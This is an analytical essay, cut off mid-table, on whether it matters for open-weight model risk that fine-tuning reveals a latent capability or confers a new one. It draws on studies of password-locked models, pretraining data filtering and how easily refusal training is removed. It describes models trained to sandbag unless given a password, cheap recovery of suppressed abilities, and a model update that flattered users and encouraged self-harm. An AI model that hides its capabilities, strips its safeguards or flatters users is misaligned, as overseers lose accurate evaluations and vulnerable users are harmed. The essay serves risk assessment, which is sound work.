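# Does It Matter for Open-Weight Risk Whether Fine-Tuning Reveals or Confers a Capability?

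## What it means to reveal or to confer a capability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as representing the model's knowledge. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the running model. Anthropic does this with Claude, so Claude's users cannot modify it. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button", because the developer cannot recall the copies once the weights are published.

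The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, and fine-tuning then trains it further on far less data. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own contracts to get the house style. Developers also fine-tune models before release, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. This refusal training does not remove what the model knows, and anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

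A model's answer to a plainly worded question may understate what it can do, so people who test models for dangerous abilities reword the question, attach tools such as a code interpreter, or fine-tune the model. Elicitation is any such effort to get a model to perform at its best on a task.

Suppose two open-weight models both fail a test in hazardous chemistry. The first, the refusing model, learned the chemistry in pretraining but was then trained to decline to answer. The second, the filtered model, never learned it, because its developer used pretraining data filtering, which means removing hazardous text before a model is first trained. The filtered model answers every question, fluently but wrongly. Someone downloads both models and fine-tunes each until it passes the test. Fine-tuning the refusing model revealed a capability, meaning that it brought out in behaviour something the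 model could already do. Until then the chemistry was a latent capability, one that a model has but does not show under ordinary use. Fine-tuning the filtered model conferred a capability that the model did not have before. The person now has two working chemistry models, and the question is whether the difference between revealing and conferring the capability matters to the risk of having published the weights.

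Test scores alone are not enough to determine whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or conferred it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call these two processes eliciting and teaching, and point out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can have identical scores before any fine-tuning. In both cases, scores then rise with more training data. Deciding which process occurred requires an account of what it means for the original model to have had the capability.

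### When a model can do something

The fullest such account is by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt the old idea that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try.

Harding and Sharadin first define the model as its core mathematical function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. They treat the wording of the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores and any content filter around the model as background conditions. This definition suits open weights rather well, because downloaders receive exactly that function and are free to set the background conditions themselves.

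Harding and Sharadin then consider and reject some simpler accounts. A single success does little to show that a model has a capability, since a program that emitted tokens at random would occasionally produce a right answer. Nor does a failure do much to show that the capability is missing. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may do badly in a dark room, and language models are notoriously sensitive to wording. These two points suggest an account that they think most practitioners assume, on which a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.

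They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will be correct when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, even though it hasn't done any addition. Memorised test answers raise the same problem in practice. Work they cite shows that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard data set of causes and effects that researchers wanted to use to test its causal reasoning.

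So they add a condition. On their analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. For convenience, they describe the model as "trying" to do X in such cases, without claiming that it has a will or intentions. Their test for trying is whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, say from 23 to 24, and stays the same when the change does not matter, say from the plus sign to the word "plus". An output can pass this test and still be wrong, so an evaluator can set aside the outputs that were not attempts and measure success among the rest. They warn that the evidence gets weaker as fewer attempts remain. They also accept that behaviour may not settle what an output was directed at, in which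 case researchers would have to examine the model's internal computation.

The refusing model's refusals are not attempts at chemistry, so they do not count as failures at it. Harding and Sharadin discuss the most common technique behind refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further on human preferences between outputs. They give several reasons to think that it leaves most underlying abilities intact. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, its usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. It changes how often the model tries, but not whether the model would succeed if it tried. The filtered model, by contrast, lacks the ability. Its answers change when the question names a different compound but not when only the phrasing differs, so they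 are attempts, and they are wrong under every prompt.

The authors raise a hard case for their own account. Suppose refusal training works so well that no prompt ever produces an attempt. We would want to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention a repair from the literature on human ability, which requires that some action be practically available to the model and that, in trying to perform that action, the model would typically do X. For a language model, practical availability is then roughly the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. The verdict is different if a perfect content filter sits between the model and its users, because the model then keeps its general ability and the filter only masks it.

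Both cases change when the weights are open. A downloader can leave out the filter, and can also fine-tune the model, which may quickly overcome refusals that withstand every prompt. On the repaired analysis, the model lacks the ability before that fine-tuning and has it afterward. Whether to call that revealing or conferring depends on how we treat fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning and the matter of degree

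Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, so they count the model before fine-tuning and the model after it as two different models. On a strict reading, a success by the fine-tuned model is therefore never a success by the original. They defend this reading by arguing that tuning an existing model does not differ in kind from training a new one that happens to start from the old one's weights. But they accept that if the model can be made to succeed with very little compute relative to the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They add that the compute required might measure how hard an ability is to elicit, but leave the idea to future work.

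"Very little" has no natural cut-off. If ten training examples restore fluent chemistry, we can infer a good deal about the original model. That inference weakens gradually as the training grows, until at ten billion words of chemistry textbooks we can infer almost nothing. I doubt that what the original model could do is a plain fact, although strictly this gradation is only in our evidence for it.

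 Reliability comes in degrees, and so does the range of background conditions that one is prepared to count.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the gradation precise. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast number of possible texts, so asking what it could conceivably output is useless. They ask instead what it can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and training, and they call this set of behaviours its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. For reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point, the ideal result has a simple form:

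$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(y|x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward for that answer, $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies what was already there. For two answers $a$ and $b$ it follows that

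$$\log \frac{q^*(a|x)}{q^*(b|x)} = \log \frac{p_0(a|x)}{p_0(b|x)} + \frac{R(x,a) - R(x,b)}{\beta}$$

If an answer starts out a million times less likely than a refusal, it becomes more likely than the refusal once its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The test score may then rise sharply even though the model could already produce the answer, which is why Li and Liu hold that a gain in performance does not by itself show that fine-tuning created a capability. No reward can raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

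Between these extremes, Li and Liu place behaviours that depend on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, such as long reasoning or the use of several tools in sequence. Ordinary sampling almost never completes such a series, but search, or rewarding the intermediate steps, can. Where a behaviour falls depends on the budget as well as the model, so the same answer can be within reach of a laboratory that draws a million samples but not of a hobbyist who draws ten. An evaluator who calls a capability latent should therefore state the elicitation budget, meaning the compute, data and skill that the evaluator uses or assumes an adversary will use. Li and Liu's argument is theoretical, and they concede that there is no single correct way to estimate accessible support.

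Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper line by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is easy to apply but works poorly here. Suppose a refusing model withstands both prompting and steering but recovers its chemistry capability after a few dozen training examples. Under this definition, the model would lack the capability, just like a filtered model that needs a large body of training text to acquire it.

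Differences of degree can still be large and fairly systematic. Donoway and colleagues argue that elicitation needs little information because the examples only have to indicate which of the model's existing competences the task calls for. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted. Teaching has to supply the competence itself, and when a task depends on many separate facts, the model may generalise poorly until training has covered most of them. They expect the two processes to produce different statistical patterns during training, and report experiments that support this. If they are right, some cases fall in between, but many real cases are mostly elicitation or mostly teaching, as with the refusing and filtered models.

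### What the model can do and what its user can do

All of this concerns claims of the form "the model can do X". Harding and Sharadin separate these from claims of the form "a user can do X with the model", and note that one can be true when the other is false. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a certain model even if the model itself can't create malware. They leave the relation between the two kinds of claim to another paper, but much of the dispute over open weights depends on it.

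The filtered model cannot do the chemistry, but a user with computing power, the right documents and some skill in training models may be able to do the chemistry with it by fine-tuning it first. (On Harding and Sharadin's way of counting, this user ends up using a different model, so "with the model" has to include making a new model from the old one.) Conversely, a user who knows neither how to fine-tune nor how to write a clever prompt cannot use the refusing model's ability to do the chemistry, at least until someone else uploads a version without the refusals.

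Claims about users depend on the minimum compute, data, skill and time an actor needs to get a given capability out of a given set of weights. This minimum varies with the actor. A chemist who can write the training examples herself needs less effort than a novice who must first find them, but she may also have had less need of the model. Many assessments therefore look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

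Recent guidance on open weights leans towards the user's side. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing the capability that a well-resourced actor can extract through fine-tuning, rather than the capability of the model as released. On this approach, an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold for malicious use at a lower level of released capability than a closed one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for analysis of the harms possible under malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" (MFT) for fine-tuning a model before release to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst case. A test of this kind measures whatever the fine-tuned model can do, wherever the ability came from, although the word "extract" suggests that the ability was already in the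 weights.

Claims about the model may still matter, because how hard it is for a user to obtain a capability may depend on what the model already had. The Singapore document cites a finding that filtering biohazard text from pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the hazardous capabilities through fine-tuning than baseline methods applied after pretraining did. If that pattern is general, knowing whether a capability is latent or absent helps predict how hard it is to obtain. If that difficulty is already known, it is less clear what else this knowledge is useful for.

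People disagree about whether the distinction matters. On the idleness view, whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred a capability makes no difference to risk once the resources needed to obtain it are fixed. Some reply that those resources are seldom known in advance, and that the distinction helps to estimate them. Others say it matters when comparing models, because two models that score alike on release may differ greatly in what a little fine-tuning brings out. It may also matter for setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or forbids release, since someone must decide how much fine-tuning to count when judging whether a model has reached that level. Others argue that a developer who released a model with a hidden ability is responsible for more of the harm than one whose model acquired the ability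 from a stranger's training data. Some critics hold that people already claim too readily that models have latent capabilities, and that this leads to bad safety decisions.

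## The argument that the distinction makes no difference to risk

If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent after fine-tuning, someone who downloaded it to misuse it has no reason to care whether the chemistry was already in the weights or came from papers he trained it on. Defenders of the idleness view hold that people estimating the risk have no reason to care either.

Their argument turns on the least an actor must spend to get a given capability out of a given set of weights. Call this the access cost, and call revealing and conferring the two routes to a capability. The argument then has four premises:

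1. The risk from releasing a model's weights depends on what people can do with the weights and the resources they have.
2. After release, the developer cannot prevent people from modifying the weights.
3. Two routes to the same capability at the same access cost enable the same harm.
4. For the capabilities of most concern, both routes are cheap.

The conclusion is that knowing the route adds nothing to an estimate of risk.

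This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and premise 3 is stricter than anything its likely supporters have written, but most of the other parts have been published. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) come closest to making the whole argument in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They use "fine-tuning a model to achieve X" to mean any training that brings a model to capability X or to some threshold level of it. They then ask how cheaper fine-tuning changes the cost-benefit calculations of small non-state groups that want to carry out chemical attacks. They assume that the benefits of an attack depend on a group's background motives, so they analyse only the costs. They usually describe fine-tuning as adding capabilities, but their analysis would be the same if the training had only uncovered X.

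Other writers group the two routes together. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can fine-tune open models "to remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities", and they count both as tampering. The forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for any procedure that puts an upper limit on how far a human adversary could get by modifying a model or interacting with it. That limit applies whether the adversary reveals a capability the model already had or gives it a new one.

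People who want developers to fine-tune models during safety testing make much the same argument. A former OpenAI employee argues for this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, and a commenter there recalls predicting in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. This reasoning applies whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or creates it.

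Leaving out the distinction is not the same as claiming that it makes no difference to risk, and some researchers think it does make a difference. According to the plain-language summary of *Bits That Count*, a conference paper on measuring what models learn from fine-tuning, a model that already "knows" how to do something dangerous "poses a very different risk than one that truly lacks that capability".

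### Screening off and the twin models

Premise 3 is a claim about conditional probability. Let "harm" be the event that someone uses the released weights to cause a given kind of harm. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cost}, \text{route}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cost})$$

In probability terms, cost screens off route from harm, which means that for anyone who knows the cost, learning the route does not change the probability of harm. Air pressure screens off a barometer reading from a storm in the same way. The reading helps a forecaster predict the storm only if the forecaster doesn't already know the pressure.

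In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. To illustrate the premise, suppose a developer releases two models. The first is trained in this way, so it can answer questions about hazardous chemistry but answers them wrongly without the password. The second has the same architecture and the same scores on everything else, but never learned the chemistry. Someone who doesn't know about the password downloads both and fine-tunes them with the same script, examples and hardware. Within a day, each model answers nine in ten of the chemistry questions correctly.

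An official who has to plan for a chemical attack has no reason to fear one of these modified models more than the other. Chan and colleagues treat risk as the product of hazard (how severe and how common the sources of harm are), exposure to the hazard, and vulnerability to its effects. A city is equally exposed and vulnerable to an attack planned with the locked twin or the blank twin. The hazard is also the same, because the same people could have produced either model with the same effort. A court might still ask which twin the man used, since blame can depend on whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred the capability.

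So the twins support premise 3, but the example makes three assumptions, any of which may fail for real pairs of models. First, anyone who fine-tunes the models needs the same amount of each resource for both. Second, the models have the same capability, not just the same score on one test. Third, the afternoon of training takes fewer resources than any other way of getting the chemistry out of either model.

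### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 covers only what people can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* also describes a counterpart to human-bounding elicitation, one that bounds how far a model might reach dangerous performance because something in its inputs "unlocks" the behaviour. An ordinary user could set off the locked twin by typing something close enough to the password, a danger the blank twin doesn't carry, however cheap it is to train. Access cost doesn't capture this danger, because it measures what someone must spend to get a capability on purpose, and people who stumble on the password weren't trying to get one. A defender of the idleness view therefore can't treat stumbling on the password as just a route with a very low access cost. It seems better to concede the point and restrict the view to deliberate misuse.

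Training on a billion words of virology would raise almost any model's score in virology, but premise 1 does not therefore make every model dangerous, because it covers resources as well as weights. Whether the higher score matters depends on whether the people of concern have the resources for that much training. An evaluator has to decide how much training to allow for, but can do so without knowing where the ability comes from.

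Most of the support for premise 2 comes from Casper and colleagues, who contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues report had over three million downloads a month. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the most that practical defences can do is "make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous".

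This concession leaves the developer more influence than premise 2 suggests, because making fine-tuning onerous makes it more expensive. Chan and colleagues cite a proof of concept for making it as hard to fine-tune a model for a chosen harmful task as to train a new model from scratch. If a defence like that worked on a large model, people could still modify the weights, but few would gain anything by doing so. This is consistent with the idleness view, since the defence affects risk through access cost, which premise 3 already allows for. But the developer still has to know whether it is trying to stop people from revealing a capability or from adding one, because making refusals harder to train away doesn't stop someone from teaching the model a new capability.

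Premise 3 has a more serious problem, because access cost varies from person to person. Suppose that each route costs $500 at market prices. Revealing the capability takes $450 of computing and $50 of training examples, while conferring it takes $100 of computing and $400 of hazardous data. A student with free use of a university cluster would pay $50 to reveal the capability and $400 to confer it. A chemist who already has the examples and the data but must rent a machine would pay $450 to reveal it and $100 to confer it. The risk of detection may also differ. The examples that reveal a capability may only need to show what kind of answer is wanted, and could look innocent, whereas collecting detailed synthesis data may attract attention. The chance of harm can therefore depend on the route even when the market price is the same.

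Premise 3 can be repaired by listing each component of the cost separately for each kind of actor. The cost then accounts for the student, the chemist and detection, so the route again makes no separate difference to risk. But the premise becomes less useful, because the more components the list has, the less often two real routes will match on all of them.

People can also share the costs. Chan and colleagues discuss spreading training across many people's machines and combining models that different people have fine-tuned separately. Either method may raise the total cost while lowering what each participant pays. In the simplest case, one person fine-tunes a model and uploads it. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, points out that anyone can download models whose safety training someone else has already removed.

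Sharing partly supports the idleness view, since after the first upload everyone else only has to download the model, whether fine-tuning revealed the capability or conferred it. But the first upload is more likely when refusals are what hides the capability, because many people have harmless reasons to remove them. A crime novelist, for example, may want a model that will discuss poison. Far fewer people have a motive to teach a model nerve-agent chemistry. Both kinds of upload do occur, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. An adversary who is willing to wait will probably be able to download a hidden capability that someone else has revealed sooner than one that someone else has conferred, and a full estimate of the effort he needs would have to include that chance.

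Then there is the question of whether two models with the same score have the same capability. Donoway and colleagues offer a simplified model of teaching in which a task draws on $n$ separate facts and each training example supplies one of them at random. The expected number of examples needed to cover them all is

$$n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx n \log n$$

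For 100 facts, the exact sum gives an average of about 519 examples to learn them all. After 200 examples, a model that started with none of the facts will still lack about 13 on average. A test that covers only the other 87 will not detect these gaps, but a long synthesis that depends on a missing fact will fail. A model that learned the facts in pretraining but refused to state them is less likely to have such gaps. Donoway and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that real networks learn so neatly.

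If the taught model has gaps, it lacks the capability that the other model has, and premise 3 does not apply to the pair. That answer is correct, but in practice an evaluator has only tests to go by. Harding and Sharadin use "operationalisation gap" for the difference between the ability a benchmark measures and the ability that matters in use, and they expect such gaps to persist for complex abilities. They also note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single success in any situation may be a concern. Unreliability is less reassuring for such outputs than for a chemical synthesis with twenty steps.

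The two routes can differ in what else they provide. Refusal training usually covers many subjects, so a person who removes it to get help with chemistry may also get help with malware and fraud, while someone who teaches a model chemistry gets help only with chemistry. Two modified models could therefore be equally dangerous in the one subject an evaluator tested, even though one is much more dangerous overall. A defender of the idleness view can again reply that the evaluator should compare the whole sets of abilities and how hard each set is to obtain. I think this reply is right, but the evaluator then has to test for everything the refusals covered.

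Besides the factual question, premise 4 has a logical gap. Premise 3 applies to routes with the same cost, and two routes can both be cheap without costing the same. Chan and colleagues assume that potential attackers vary in how much they would gain, on balance, from malicious use. Lowering the cost raises the net gain for all of them, so more find an attack worthwhile. Suppose that of a thousand people who would like to misuse a model, 300 would spend $10 on it and 40 would spend $1,000. A laboratory would call either sum cheap, but seven and a half times as many people would pay the lower one. Premise 4 therefore has to mean that nearly everyone who would pay for the cheaper route would also pay for the more expensive one. This is plausible for a state weapons programme but much less so for hobbyists.

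Only measurements can show how much more effort it takes to teach a model a capability than to elicit one it already has. *Bits That Count* gives some reason to expect a large difference, since eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

### The route as evidence about cost

Even if premise 3 is exactly true, the conclusion does not follow from it. For someone who knows the route but not the cost, the probability of harm is an average over the possible costs:

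$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{route}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{harm} \mid c)\, P(c \mid \text{route})$$

Premise 3 lets us omit the route from the first factor in the sum, but it doesn't restrict the second factor, the probability of each cost given the route. If revealing a capability tends to be cheaper than conferring it, then learning that the capability is latent should raise one's estimate of the risk. The route, like the barometer, is informative as long as we don't know the quantity that screens it off, which here is the cost.

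Donoway and colleagues' contrast between eliciting and teaching gives a reason to expect such a difference. They argue that a latent capability may be within reach of actors with limited resources, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. Predictability also matters because an evaluator who knows that a model has to learn several hundred separate facts can roughly estimate the effort required. If the model already has the facts, eliciting them could take anything from a long search to one well-chosen example, depending on whether someone finds the right method.

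Before release, nobody knows what methods people will later find. A successful attempt by the evaluator gives an upper limit on the resources needed to access the capability, since someone else may need fewer. A failed attempt shows only that the methods tried did not work within the budget. Hofstätter and colleagues report that people have brought out latent capabilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community, and that better techniques could make an open model much more dangerous over time. A developer that keeps its weights private can repeat its tests as techniques improve and respond to bad results. After an open release, it can still repeat the tests, but it cannot withdraw the copies.

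An example with invented numbers shows how much the route could matter. An evaluator tries to get hazardous chemistry out of a model by fine-tuning it, and fails. If the capability is latent, the chance that someone later finds a cheap route to it is 0.6. If it is absent, the chance is 0.1. The evaluator thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so the overall chance of a cheap route is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

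The evaluator should raise the estimate to 0.6 after learning that the capability is latent, or lower it to 0.1 after learning that it is absent.

To add premise 3, we can assume that the chance of serious harm is 0.2 if someone finds a cheap route to the capability and 0.01 if no one does, whether the capability was latent or absent.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance of a cheap route | Chance of harm |
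|---|---|---|
| The capability is latent | 0.60 | 0.124 |
| The capability is absent | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Neither (even odds) | 0.35 | 0.0765 |

In this example, once we know the cost, whether fine-tuning reveals or confers the capability makes no further difference to the chance of harm, because the figures 0.2 and 0.01 are the same for both kinds of model. But if we don't know the cost, the chance of harm is over four times as high when the capability is latent.

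The information can also change what a developer does. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance of a cheap route is below 0.25, and it currently estimates that chance at 0.35. It would withhold the model, and would still do so after learning that the capability is latent, but it would release the model after learning that the capability is absent. If its limit were 0.05, it would withhold the model in either case, so finding out whether the capability is latent or absent would be wasted effort.

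The even odds already take the failed attempt into account. Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a two-thirds chance that the model had the capability in latent form, and expected the attempt to succeed half the time if it did and never if it didn't. The chance that the capability is latent and the attempt fails is then one third (two thirds times a half), and the chance that the capability is absent and the attempt fails is also one third. A failed attempt of this quality therefore lowers the probability of a latent capability from two thirds to one half, which is far from showing that the model lacks the chemistry.

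The distinction helps only if an evaluator can tell whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability without first learning how much the fine-tuning costs. Sometimes the developer can check its own records. If it removed the hazardous text before pretraining, the capability is more likely to be absent. This evidence is easy to get but imperfect. Casper and colleagues cite successes at filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons, but also a finding that one implementation was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They also list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes the filters.

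Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that an evaluator can compute from the records of a training run. It adds up how badly the model predicts each training answer just before training on it, then subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights after $i-1$ examples, $\theta^*$ is the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples. The result, called excess description length, estimates how much information the model has learned from the training data that also helps it on new examples. As the training set grows, the amount per example falls steadily if training elicits a capability, but it may rise at first if training teaches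 one, while the model is still learning the parts it needs.

The measure has limits for this purpose. It depends on the training method, so comparisons need the same method throughout, and Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for training on example answers, not for reinforcement learning. It also needs a run in which the model learned something. In their analysis of training on random answers, which can't teach anything general, the measure is about zero. An evaluator could use it to judge whether training was revealing or conferring a capability if the model's chemistry had improved somewhat, even without reaching a dangerous level. But if training changed nothing, the result would be roughly zero whether the model had a hidden capability or lacked it entirely.

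Suppose one of two similar models has chemistry knowledge locked behind a password, and the other lacks that knowledge. A man fine-tunes each for an afternoon, after which both can do the chemistry. If an afternoon of fine-tuning were the least effort needed for either model, it would not matter whether fine-tuning revealed the capability or conferred it. But anyone who discovers the password can get the chemistry from the locked model by typing a few words. Fine-tuning was the easiest method the man knew of, and he has more reason to expect a much easier one for the locked model than for the other.

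A defender of the idleness view can accept all of this and reply that whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability is only a proxy for how hard the capability is to access. An evaluator with a good measurement of that difficulty should use it instead of the proxy. That seems right, and it doesn't undermine premise 3. But a defender who gives this reply must concede that the distinction can inform people who have to decide on a release before they know how hard access is.

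The reply is most open to attack on its figures of 0.6 and 0.1, which rest on the assumption that cheap methods turn up much more often for latent capabilities than for absent ones. New methods also make it cheaper to teach a model a capability it lacks. Chan and colleagues describe one technique that cut the number of weights to be trained in GPT-3 by four orders of magnitude, and another that, combined with it, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold. If such advances lowered the cost of conferring a capability as far and as often as new tricks lower the cost of revealing one, the two figures would be equal. Knowing whether fine-tuning had revealed or conferred a capability would then tell an evaluator nothing about the risk, even if the evaluator did not know the cost.

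## What it costs to obtain a hidden capability and an absent one

The idleness view holds only if both routes require few resources for the capabilities that people worry about most, few enough that anyone willing to take one route would be willing to take the other. Researchers have measured some of what each route requires. Since 2023, several teams have deliberately suppressed abilities in models and recorded how much training restored them. In 2025, another team built models that had never learned a particular body of knowledge, then tried to train it in. Computing time cost very little on either route, at least for the small models these teams used. The routes differ most in the data and expertise they require, which are harder to price.

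### Recovering an ability that training has suppressed

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to an ability when fine-tuning appears to remove it. They used small models and artificial tasks so that they could be sure what each model had learned. In the main task, a model first learned to count how often the letters *a*, *b* or *c* appeared in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count only *b*. In some versions every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

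Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining quickly got worse at counting a during this fine-tuning. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability if the fine-tuning had changed the weights gently. A simple classifier could often still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an ability that was still there.

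They also trained the models to count a again. Models that had often counted b in pretraining did well within 100 to 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Models that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000. A model that had learned only to count b reached perfect accuracy on a after 4,500 steps, and only with larger updates. The earlier ability therefore sped up training a great deal in some versions of the experiment and rather little in others.

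A second experiment comes closer to the comparison that the idleness view depends on. Jain and colleagues pretrained language models to write simple English stories with certain features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models in six ways to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model's pretraining data had no stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

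| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, all six versions | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Twists suppressed, the two versions that started at 12% | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models in the last two rows are close to a real pair of twins, since they scored alike at the start and at the end. In between, the control needed 300 steps to reach a level that both suppressed versions had reached within 30. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because some fall as training goes on and nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each rests on a small sample of stories. Although the final scores were equal, the control's prediction loss never got as low as that of the suppressed models. Still, after 3,000 steps, either kind of model could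 produce stories with twists.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested abilities that are harder to teach than a plot twist, in larger models, most of them with about seven billion parameters (weights). They locked each model with a password, like the locked twin in the previous section, by training it to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters, whenever the prompt lacked the password. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning, without using the password, on programming problems, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

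On tasks with long answers, a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and going from 4 examples to 512 added little. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. Training on one recognisable kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds, and it could recover abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. So a person may be able to recover a hidden capability without any examples of it.

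To check whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually shallow, Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models from the start of their training, on a toy task, and found broadly similar results. Hofstätter and colleagues later built their own password-locked models and again found fine-tuning the most effective of the methods they compared. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

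People now remove refusals from open models with similarly little further training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out, though, that in such cases it isn't always clear whether the training uncovers an ability or restores it, whereas a password-locked model is built to have the ability and show it only when given the password.

Hidden capabilities are easier for some people to obtain than for others. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on worked examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but short of their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Even good examples left a large gap when the task was finding faults in code. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this if somebody can tell good outputs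 from bad ones and the model's first attempts are not too poor. A novice who can neither write a correct synthesis nor recognise one may therefore get less out of a locked chemistry model than a chemist would.

### Training in what a filter kept out

The most thorough test of absent capabilities comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained a series of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in whether their training text had been filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

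The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. A document with fewer than two of them passes. The rest go to a small classifier trained to separate papers on threat-related topics from ordinary biology. A version called the strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list catches. This removed about 8% of the general web text and 9% of the higher-quality text that the models saw at the end of training. The strong filter deliberately removes more than it needs to. On one set of test documents, the list caught 98% of what the researchers wanted to remove, but more than half of the documents it caught did not need removing. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to training computation.

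O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a model could help anyone make a weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but harmless in itself. The test is easier to game than it looks, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version the model never sees the four options together, and the score depends on which answer it finds most probable after the question. These are the scores before any attack:

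| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
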